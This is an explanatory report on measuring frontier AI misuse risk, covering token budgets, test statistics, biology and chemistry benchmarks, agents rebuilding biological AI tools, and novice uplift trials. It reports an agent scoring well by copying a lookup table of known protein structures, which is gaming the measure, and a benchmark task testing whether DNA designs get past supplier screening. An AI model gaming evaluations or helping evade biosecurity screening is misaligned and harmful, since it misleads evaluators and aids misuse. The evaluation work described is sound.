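Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each run. Until late 2025 the cap rarely mattered much in cyber tests, because many agents got stuck early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that this had changed by March 2026. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve another 8 percent or so of UK AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Runs under the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which even a novice could afford.

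UK AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon. *More compute, more capability* defines this as the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when UK AISI described it earlier in 2026. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60 percent steeper over the past year's models.

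The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. In one simulated attack, which UK AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Larger budgets do not help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, comparing scores at the budgets evaluators typically allow with scores at much larger ones.

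| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

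Gains in software are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets there. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The medical result is harder to explain by the starting budget, because the models gained almost nothing from hundreds of times more computing. UK AISI argues that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, large budgets are essential in cyber tests and less important for written answers about biology. But one medical benchmark, marked by a small, older model, is weak evidence for a general rule about biology.

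Feedback can also inflate a score. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25 points if the testers told the model whether each answer was right and by 9 points if they didn't. Someone attacking a computer often gets such feedback from the target, while someone following written advice on an experiment may wait days for an unclear result. Testers should give the model as much feedback as the real task would provide.

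A large developer can afford a thorough agent evaluation at these budgets. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes one with five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens a run. At UK AISI's average of $10 a run, those 535 runs would cost a little over $5,000, although newer models may cost more. UK AISI wants to find the smallest budget at which a model has stopped solving new tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also level off because testers limited the agent's time or number of steps. A published score should therefore come with its budget, and preferably with scores at several budgets, so readers can see whether it was still rising.

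### What ten attempts can settle

If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, its developer may report a 10 percent success rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. That range is a 95 percent confidence interval calculated by Wilson's method, which is commonly used for small samples. A model with a true rate of 2 percent will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 18 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40 percent will succeed no more than once about 5 percent of the time.

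Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of failing all ten attempts. Testers need 14 straight failures to rule out a 20 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence, 59 to rule out 5 percent and about 300 to rule out 1 percent. For harms as large as those the thresholds describe, even a 1 percent success rate could matter. UK AISI acknowledged that its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

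Repeating the same tasks removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the confidence interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 61 to 79 percent, assuming the questions are a random sample of that population. Asking the same 100 questions again shows how consistent the model is on them, but another 100 might still be easier or harder. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more useful for assessing misuse, because an attacker's problems won't be the ones in the test.

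NIST also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a method that estimates each question's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. On data from 22 AI models, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. It requires more assumptions about the questions, but evaluators can check some of those assumptions.

### The combined capability scale

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one scale using a related method, item response theory, which comes from the marking of human exams. It gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. The method can compare models that took different tests, because solving half of a hard set earns a higher rating than solving half of an easy one. Among models that took the same tests,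 the rating depends only on how many tasks each model solved, not which ones.

CAISI's charts use the same formula as chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten and a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 percent chance is odds of 1. Starting from there, a 200-point lead raises the odds to about 3.16, which is a 76 percent chance (3.16/4.16), and a 400-point lead raises them to 10, which is a 91 percent chance.

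| Weaker model's chance | Chance with a 200-point lead | Chance with a 400-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The same lead thus amounts to 43 percentage points on a hard task but only 9 on an easy one. Its practical importance depends on how difficult the dangerous tasks are, which the scale does not measure.

A single score can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. CAISI fitted an overall scale to 15 benchmarks across 35 models and a separate scale to cyber tests. GLM-5.2 scored close to a model released in December 2025 on the overall scale and close to one released in February 2026 on the cyber scale. The overall benchmarks cover software, mathematics, general science and cyber tasks, but none measures how much a model can help with a biological weapon. A high overall rating is a good reason to test a model for weapons-related abilities,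 but it is not enough to replace those tests.

### Human baselines and automated graders

A score of 40 percent may be excellent or poor, depending on how well people do on the same test. For this reason, the network recommends human baselines with enough participants to be statistically sound. METR (2026) adds that comparing models with people helps predict how a model will do on new tasks.

The people in the baseline should resemble the actor in the threat model. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The five models in CAISI's main comparison scored between 90 and 96 percent on it. These scores suggest that the models know much that a novice does not. But answering a science question is different from guiding a novice through a procedure, and a baseline of people answering questions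 can't measure the difference. Testers also can't assume that a question people find hard will be hard for a model. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models.

Testers increasingly use another language model to grade long answers. It is fast and applies one rubric to thousands of answers, but even a small error rate can distort the measurement of a rare ability. Suppose a model gives a dangerous and correct answer 2 percent of the time, and the grader wrongly passes 5 percent of the rest. The measured rate will be about 7 percent, and most of the apparent successes will be false. A grader that is too strict can miss the ability altogether. The network advises testers to compare the grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample. For weapons-related tests, the humans need to be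 specialists, since a confident wrong answer can easily fool anyone else.

The answer key can be wrong too. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. After they removed the faulty items, nearly all the agents looked better at judging their own success.

### Saturated tests and leaked questions

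Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, all five models in its main comparison scored between 95 and 100 percent. UK AISI had the same problem with its cyber suite. Two models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so UK AISI could no longer estimate an upper limit for those models.

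A low score on an easy test of a necessary skill is reassuring, but a perfect score shows only that the test is too easy for the model. Anthropic had this problem, called saturation, by February 2026, when its models passed most of the quick biology tests. Testers then need harder tasks, and METR expects many of the tests based on human ability to stop being useful as models get very good.

If a benchmark's questions appeared in a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination, the model may also score highly by recalling the answers without having the skill. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping the questions private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test.

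GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a public software benchmark and by 19 on PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench raises the suspicion that GLM-5.2 had memorised public tests, but doesn't prove it, because PortBench could simply be harder. If we treat the scores as chances of success, Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both benchmarks.

In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which tests models on data they have not seen before. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an initial focus on models that handle images as well as text, not on misuse. If testers keep questions private, outsiders can't check whether they are fair, correctly marked or relevant to the threat.

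Internet access creates a similar problem during the test, since a model may find the answers online. According to Smith, NIST considers the decision to allow it especially important. Cutting off access keeps the model from looking up answers, but it also removes a tool that an attacker's agent would have. The model will therefore probably be somewhat more capable when an attacker uses it than it was in the test.

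## Testing biological and chemical knowledge and skill

The first published tests in biology and chemistry were multiple-choice quizzes that measured what a model knows. Newer tests focus more on what a model can help a person do. They require it to work out why an experiment failed, write a laboratory procedure, or carry out part of a design project as an agent. In all of these tests the model works alone, and testers compare its score with human experts' scores where those are available.

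### The early question sets

The best-known early question set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which test dual-use concepts and are based on the work of academic and professional experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of Meta's coding model CWM, compares four open-weight models on WMDP. They scored between 78 and 86 percent in biology and between 65 and 77 percent in chemistry, where guessing would earn about 25 percent. CWM came last in both subjects, which supports the argument that releasing it added little to what anyone could already download, although the baseline for that comparison changes with each new model.

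LAB-Bench, also from 2024, tested whether a model could act as a biologist's research assistant and had nothing to do with weapons. Its tasks included finding literature, looking things up in databases, reading figures and reasoning about laboratory protocols, according to *LifeSciBench*, a later benchmark from OpenAI. Scientists write each LifeSciBench task together with a marking rubric, and other experts review it. Such tests are relevant to misuse only because the skills they measure are dual use.

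Most of the easier questions are no longer useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), applied item response theory to biology benchmarks and found that many of the tasks were saturated. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. That relevance is still a theory, and progress on these tasks doesn't confirm it.

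### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical know-how. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover laboratory work in virology and focus on experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out openly hazardous material, so the test is a proxy for dangerous work. A model has to select every correct answer to a question, which makes lucky guesses rare. A score of 50 percent on the VCT is therefore more impressive than the same score on WMDP.

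SecureBio later added private tests of molecular biology, high-concern pathogens and very rare expert knowledge. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or risk frameworks. When several companies use the same test, readers can compare their models. But SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, which gives it a financial tie to companies whose models it assesses.

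Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only biology evaluations in use whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, because they usually come with example questions. SecureBio's private tests are harder to interpret because readers have to trust SecureBio's description of what the questions measure.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

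From 2 to 9 April 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions) of the model. OpenAI had switched off the outer filter on biological content but left the model's trained refusals in place. SecureBio tested the later checkpoint on four sets of questions, with the model set to reason at great length.

| Test | What it covers | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
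| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, including images | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of especially high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Advanced knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

On all four tests, SecureBio placed the model in the 100th percentile of its human experts. The model outscored everyone except one expert who answered only two questions on World Class Bio. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are imprecise. That is unlikely to explain the result, because a few experts should then have beaten the model by luck, and almost none did. It is harder to know how much effort the experts put in.

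The VCT score was the highest SecureBio had recorded for any model. Some older models appear to have done better on the other tests, but only on the questions they agreed to answer. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90 percent of the pathogen test and scored higher on the questions it answered. Those questions may well have been easier or less sensitive than the ones it refused, so the score is a poor guide to how it would have done on the whole test.

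The results for agents were strong but less conclusive. ABC-Bench has three tasks that combine biology with programming and correspond to steps on a possible path to harm, from designing a DNA sequence to assembling it. One of them tests whether an agent's designs would get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and outscored the median expert, but it set no records. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks for simple mistakes, such as wrongly indented code. A user could correct these in minutes, so the score probably understates what a person and the model could do together.

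The comparison with experts is also weaker for agent tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that experts' scores varied widely, probably with their motivation, biological insight and coding ability. Every task required Python programming, so a model could beat a good biologist by being a better programmer. The article also found that models were weaker at making conceptual leaps beyond published methods.

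Refusals caused most of the uncertainty. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23 percent of its attempts at the screening task, yet it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an agent uses biological AI tools to redesign a protein, it refused often on most tasks and in every run of one task. After excluding the refused runs, SecureBio judged GPT-5.5 comparable to other leading models on ABLE, but said the small remaining sample made it difficult to draw conclusions. SecureBio also had expert scores for only three of the nine tasks. OpenAI could have removed most of the difficulty by supplying a version that had not been trained to refuse.

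Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning the checkpoints. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. The model is unlikely to have memorised an unpublished study, so the match is better evidence of scientific reasoning than many benchmark questions can provide. In another conversation, the model misread a paper and kept defending its mistake until the scientist pointed it out.

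SecureBio concluded that the main concern was the model helping experts with sophisticated planning. It thought novices would probably gain less, because the model tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. That judgment depends on the model continuing to withhold such detail, because on the VCT, where it refused no questions, it showed plenty of the practical knowledge that novices lack.

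### Models released since

OpenAI gave SecureBio better access for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the assessors received several configurations of the same checkpoint, including one with neither trained-in refusals nor outer filters for biology. Access began on 26 October, and SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability. (It also found a weakness in the model's own refusals, which OpenAI fixed before release.)

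The lack of a step change is only mildly reassuring, since earlier OpenAI models had already outscored the experts. SecureBio's dashboard, which covers more than three years of models from nine companies, shows leading models above the expert baselines and scores still rising. Results are harder to compare when each company tests its own models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

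OpenAI has also begun to use tests without published answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of them:

- Bio-Probe asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics have not yet published.
- EUREKA-Bench asks for new methods in computational biology, and grades their accuracy and their novelty separately.
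- An evaluation by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

These tests come closer to the threat of an expert team making a new weapon, where nobody knows the answers in advance, but they are small or artificial. Suppose a model got 14 of the 21 results in Bio-Probe right. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 45 to 83 percent, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was doing no better than a coin toss. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench as exploratory.

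### Protocols and troubleshooting

The UK AI Security Institute runs its own private tests. Its general question sets for biology and chemistry each have more than 280 open-ended questions, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The institute's experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to 60 percent higher in relative terms, which would mean a score of about 61 percent in biology.

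Most of these experts held PhDs in relevant subjects, but the institute also accepted equivalent professionals, such as those with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Policy experience is a reasonable qualification for some questions, but it is weak evidence that someone can rescue a failed experiment. The baseline therefore may not represent the standard of a working laboratory scientist.

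Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to practical help. The institute asks models to write protocols for dual-use biology procedures, and language models grade them out of 10 using a rubric. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the rubric, which few benchmarks do. The laboratory tried only selected protocols, so the results support the pass mark in general but do not show that every high-scoring protocol would work.

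Models have made their largest gains over experts in troubleshooting. The experts scored 44 percent on the biology questions and 38 percent on chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested beat them. The best model scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts. If that comparison is with the biologists, the model's score was a little over 80 percent.

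Some problems are easier to photograph than to describe, so the institute also wrote questions with the kind of pictures a novice might send from the lab. The experts scored 42, 48 and 64 percent on three sets of these questions. Models did much worse than a PhD student would until mid-2025, when some outscored the experts for the first time.

Agents were weaker at longer tasks. Even from general instructions, they could find and download the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. But they struggled to complete the whole design and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. All these results come from models released up to October 2025. UK AISI's blog lists no further chemistry or biology work until two posts in October 2026, both about specialised biological AI tools.

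### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, for example to predict a protein's structure or design a new one. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists at first treated the risk from these tools as separate from the risk from chatbots. The specialists expected chatbots to "raise the floor" by informing novices, and specialised tools to "raise the ceiling" for experts. Coding agents blur that distinction because they might build or modify a specialised tool for someone who couldn't do so unaided.

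Some developers keep a tool's code and parameters private, either to make money from it or to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AISI, 2026) explains that an agent would undermine this protection if it could reconstruct the tool from public information. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of AISI and SecureBio, tested whether four coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three tools: a closed-source program for designing molecules, which the paper does not name, and two open ones for designing proteins, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3.

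Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, with the training data but no internet access. It made three attempts to rebuild the tool using only the abstract of the paper describing it, and three using the full text. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance on one measure, as a percentage of the original's. The table gives the average scores for agents that had the full paper.

| Agent | Closed molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
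|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (by copying known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The result for ProteinMPNN is the most impressive. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the tool's own training code for the same 12 hours, it reached 89 percent of the published performance, and Claude Opus 5 beat that comfortably. The agents were optimising for a single measure, so a score above 100 percent doesn't mean that Opus built a better tool. Opus may also have remembered some of the work, since ProteinMPNN dates from 2022, its code is public, and an automated check found signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 attempts on it.

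Memorisation is less of a problem for the closed tool, where the check flagged 3 of 24 attempts. The closed tool also matters most for access controls, because nobody outside the developer has its code, but it was the least complex of the three tools and the easiest to score well on. The score was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may have no use. The experiment therefore shows that keeping code secret offers limited protection for simple functions, but it does not show that agents can recreate everything a closed tool does.

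No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly perfectly, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues compared its output with a public database and found that it had used a lookup table of known protein structures. Opus reached 60 percent on its best attempt with the paper, but its proteins almost entirely lacked a common structural feature found in nearly all of RFdiffusion3's. These failures are hard to interpret because even the official training code scored zero within 12 hours, so more computing time might have helped.

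Attempts cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool. Having the full paper helped the agents only modestly, raising the average for ProteinMPNN from 84.5 to 92.2 percent, so publishing less detail might not protect a tool much. Obtaining the training data could be a more serious obstacle. The agents received it ready-made, but someone copying a tool in secret would have to find it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest more research on controlling access to data. They also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so the results may understate what the strongest models of the time could do.

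### DualChem

Scale AI developed the chemistry benchmark DualChem with the US testing centre. Its 600 questions could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). The centre and other government specialists advised on the scope and the categories, which include molecular design, synthesis and purification. Scale keeps the questions private, according to FedScoop.

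Scale tested more than 30 models on DualChem. They answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. In a linked trial, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent unaided, so the average model probably has more chemical knowledge than they do. However, these graduates are a much less demanding comparison than the experts used as baselines in biology, and DualChem's scores can't show whether models have surpassed experienced chemists.

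The models often recognised that a question was potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing. This alone is not clearly a fault, because the questions all have legitimate uses and a model that refused every one it recognised as dual-use would be useless to working chemists. Developers also want their models to be good at such work. In the same season, OpenAI released a drug discovery benchmark, described in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, that scores models on interpreting molecular structures and choosing compounds to test next.

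More worryingly, models' ratings of risk severity agreed only weakly with experts' ratings, so the models often couldn't tell a mildly sensitive question from a dangerous one. Sehwag also told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency". A developer could reasonably let a model answer most dual-use questions, but only if the model or a filter around it can identify the few it shouldn't answer.

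### Is this laboratory skill?

Critics of these tests argue that book knowledge does not amount to laboratory skill. A model can describe a technique, but it cannot give the user the manual skill to carry it out or supply the equipment and materials. Much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model could outscore every virologist on a written test and still be little help to a novice.

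SecureBio argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They note that about 7,500 students, some still at high school, compete each year in a contest to engineer biological systems. If beginners can learn the manual skills fairly quickly and a model can supply some of the expert judgment, the barrier is lower than it looks.

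That reply is persuasive about basic skills, but it relies on Jia and colleagues' disputed premise that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If the route instead requires repeatedly diagnosing unfamiliar failures, a novice's quick progress with basic techniques matters much less. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because specialists rightly keep evidence about particular routes confidential.

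Troubleshooting tests partly answer the objection. They measure the expert judgment that takes longest to learn, and models now score higher on them than the experts who took them. But know-how is no longer entirely tacit once someone has written it down as a problem with a correct answer, so the tests can cover judgment that experts can put into words, but not muscle memory. The question writer also picks out the relevant details, which a novice in a laboratory may miss or misdescribe.

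A test score also does not measure physical obstacles, such as obtaining materials or working unnoticed. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far existing evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio's AI work, also call the relationship between benchmark scores and that risk an open question. A high score is good evidence only that a model has removed one obstacle, the lack of expert advice.

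Some evidence suggests that the quality of advice matters in practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial in which models had not given novices a clear advantage. The models had often given wrong advice, which held the novices back along with their lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the trial's result may not be a reliable guide to what a novice could do with one of them.

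## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. It directly measures how much the model helps, whereas a benchmark score only suggests how good the model's advice might be. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the public ones have had mixed results. Models have helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on paper and on computers, but in the largest public laboratory trial they made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

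### How a trial works

Researchers start by recruiting people who resemble the actor in the threat model. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, wanted novices for its laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, so it accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates.

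The researchers then randomly assign people to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the most skilled or motivated might pick the model, and the researchers couldn't tell how much it contributed to their success. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups, though only roughly when the groups are small. Both groups can use the resources they would have without the model, usually web search with its AI features blocked.

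Participants work on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Active Site set five laboratory tasks, including cell culture and molecular cloning, that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should register which outcome will count as the main result. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report the one that came out best. The graders should not know who had the model. At Active Site, two couriers who did no grading collected the samples and mixed those from both groups. Participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try. Finally, the researchers compare the groups and estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

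### Differences, ratios and odds

The absolute difference is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. The ratio is the rate with the model divided by the rate without it.

Suppose 100 novices work with a model and 100 without, and six succeed with it and two without it. It would be accurate to report that the model tripled the success rate, but the difference is only 4 percentage points, and only eight people succeeded in total. If one more person in the control group (the group without the model) had succeeded, the rate would only have doubled. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 14.5 for the ratio of success rates and from about −2 to +11 points for the difference, so the model might slightly hinder novices or make them many times more successful.

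Readers need both the difference between the success rates and their ratio. If 1,000 such novices attempted the task, a true difference of 4 percentage points would mean 40 more successes, which is alarming if each one could lead to a catastrophe. A ratio of 3 would matter much less if only one unaided novice in a million succeeded.

Many trials instead report an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds without it. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but much larger when success is common. If a model raises the success rate from 50 to 80 percent, the ratio of success rates is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4.

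The distinction between odds and probability affects one of the best-known results in the field. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is accurate only if very few people succeeded without a model.

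| Success rate with the internet alone | Rate with a model, if the odds ratio is 4.7 | Ordinary ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The models clearly helped, since even an odds ratio of 2.8 would raise a 10 percent success rate to 24 percent. But the novices only had to write a protocol, which is a different task from carrying one out.

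### Trials on paper and on computers

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI published trials that Hong and colleagues class as studies of written planning and information retrieval. These trials are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the first model that UK AISI found to outscore experts at troubleshooting.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent study, mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models from around mid-2025, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 3.5 times as high with the models, a difference of about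 12 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without, while experts working without AI scored 22 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

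The design was weaker than it appears from these numbers. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so each served as their own comparison, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general, however many questions they answered. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most did a single coding or long-form task. Some participants had evaluated language models before and may have used them better than an ordinary novice would.

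The models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53 percent with them and 58 percent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because every participant received the key research paper, so nobody had to search for it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49 percent and the novices 25 percent. The novices evidently didn't get good answers from the models or didn't trust the answers they got. Uplift could therefore grow without new models if people get better at using the ones they have.

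Developers also run their own trials. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models could help novices acquire biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

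A trial with very few participants can show a large difference by chance. In a trial with five people in each group, four might succeed with the model and one without it. Even if the model made no difference to who succeeded, random assignment would put at least four of those five people in the model group about 10 percent of the time.

System cards also tend to leave out the details needed to judge a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One said it was often hard to tell from these documents what had been done: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

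### The laboratory trial

Active Site's trial had 153 participants, who worked for eight weeks in 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could plausibly have changed the completion rate by anything from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

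Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. The trial is good evidence against a gain that large but poor evidence against a smaller one, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

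The other results slightly favour the models. In cell culture, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise about 6 percent of the time. People with models succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed the initial pipetting exercise. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher with models than without.

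Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result would be. I think the trial shows that mid-2025 models probably helped novices start tasks and get further through them, but did not help many more of them finish.

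### Why advice may fail at the bench

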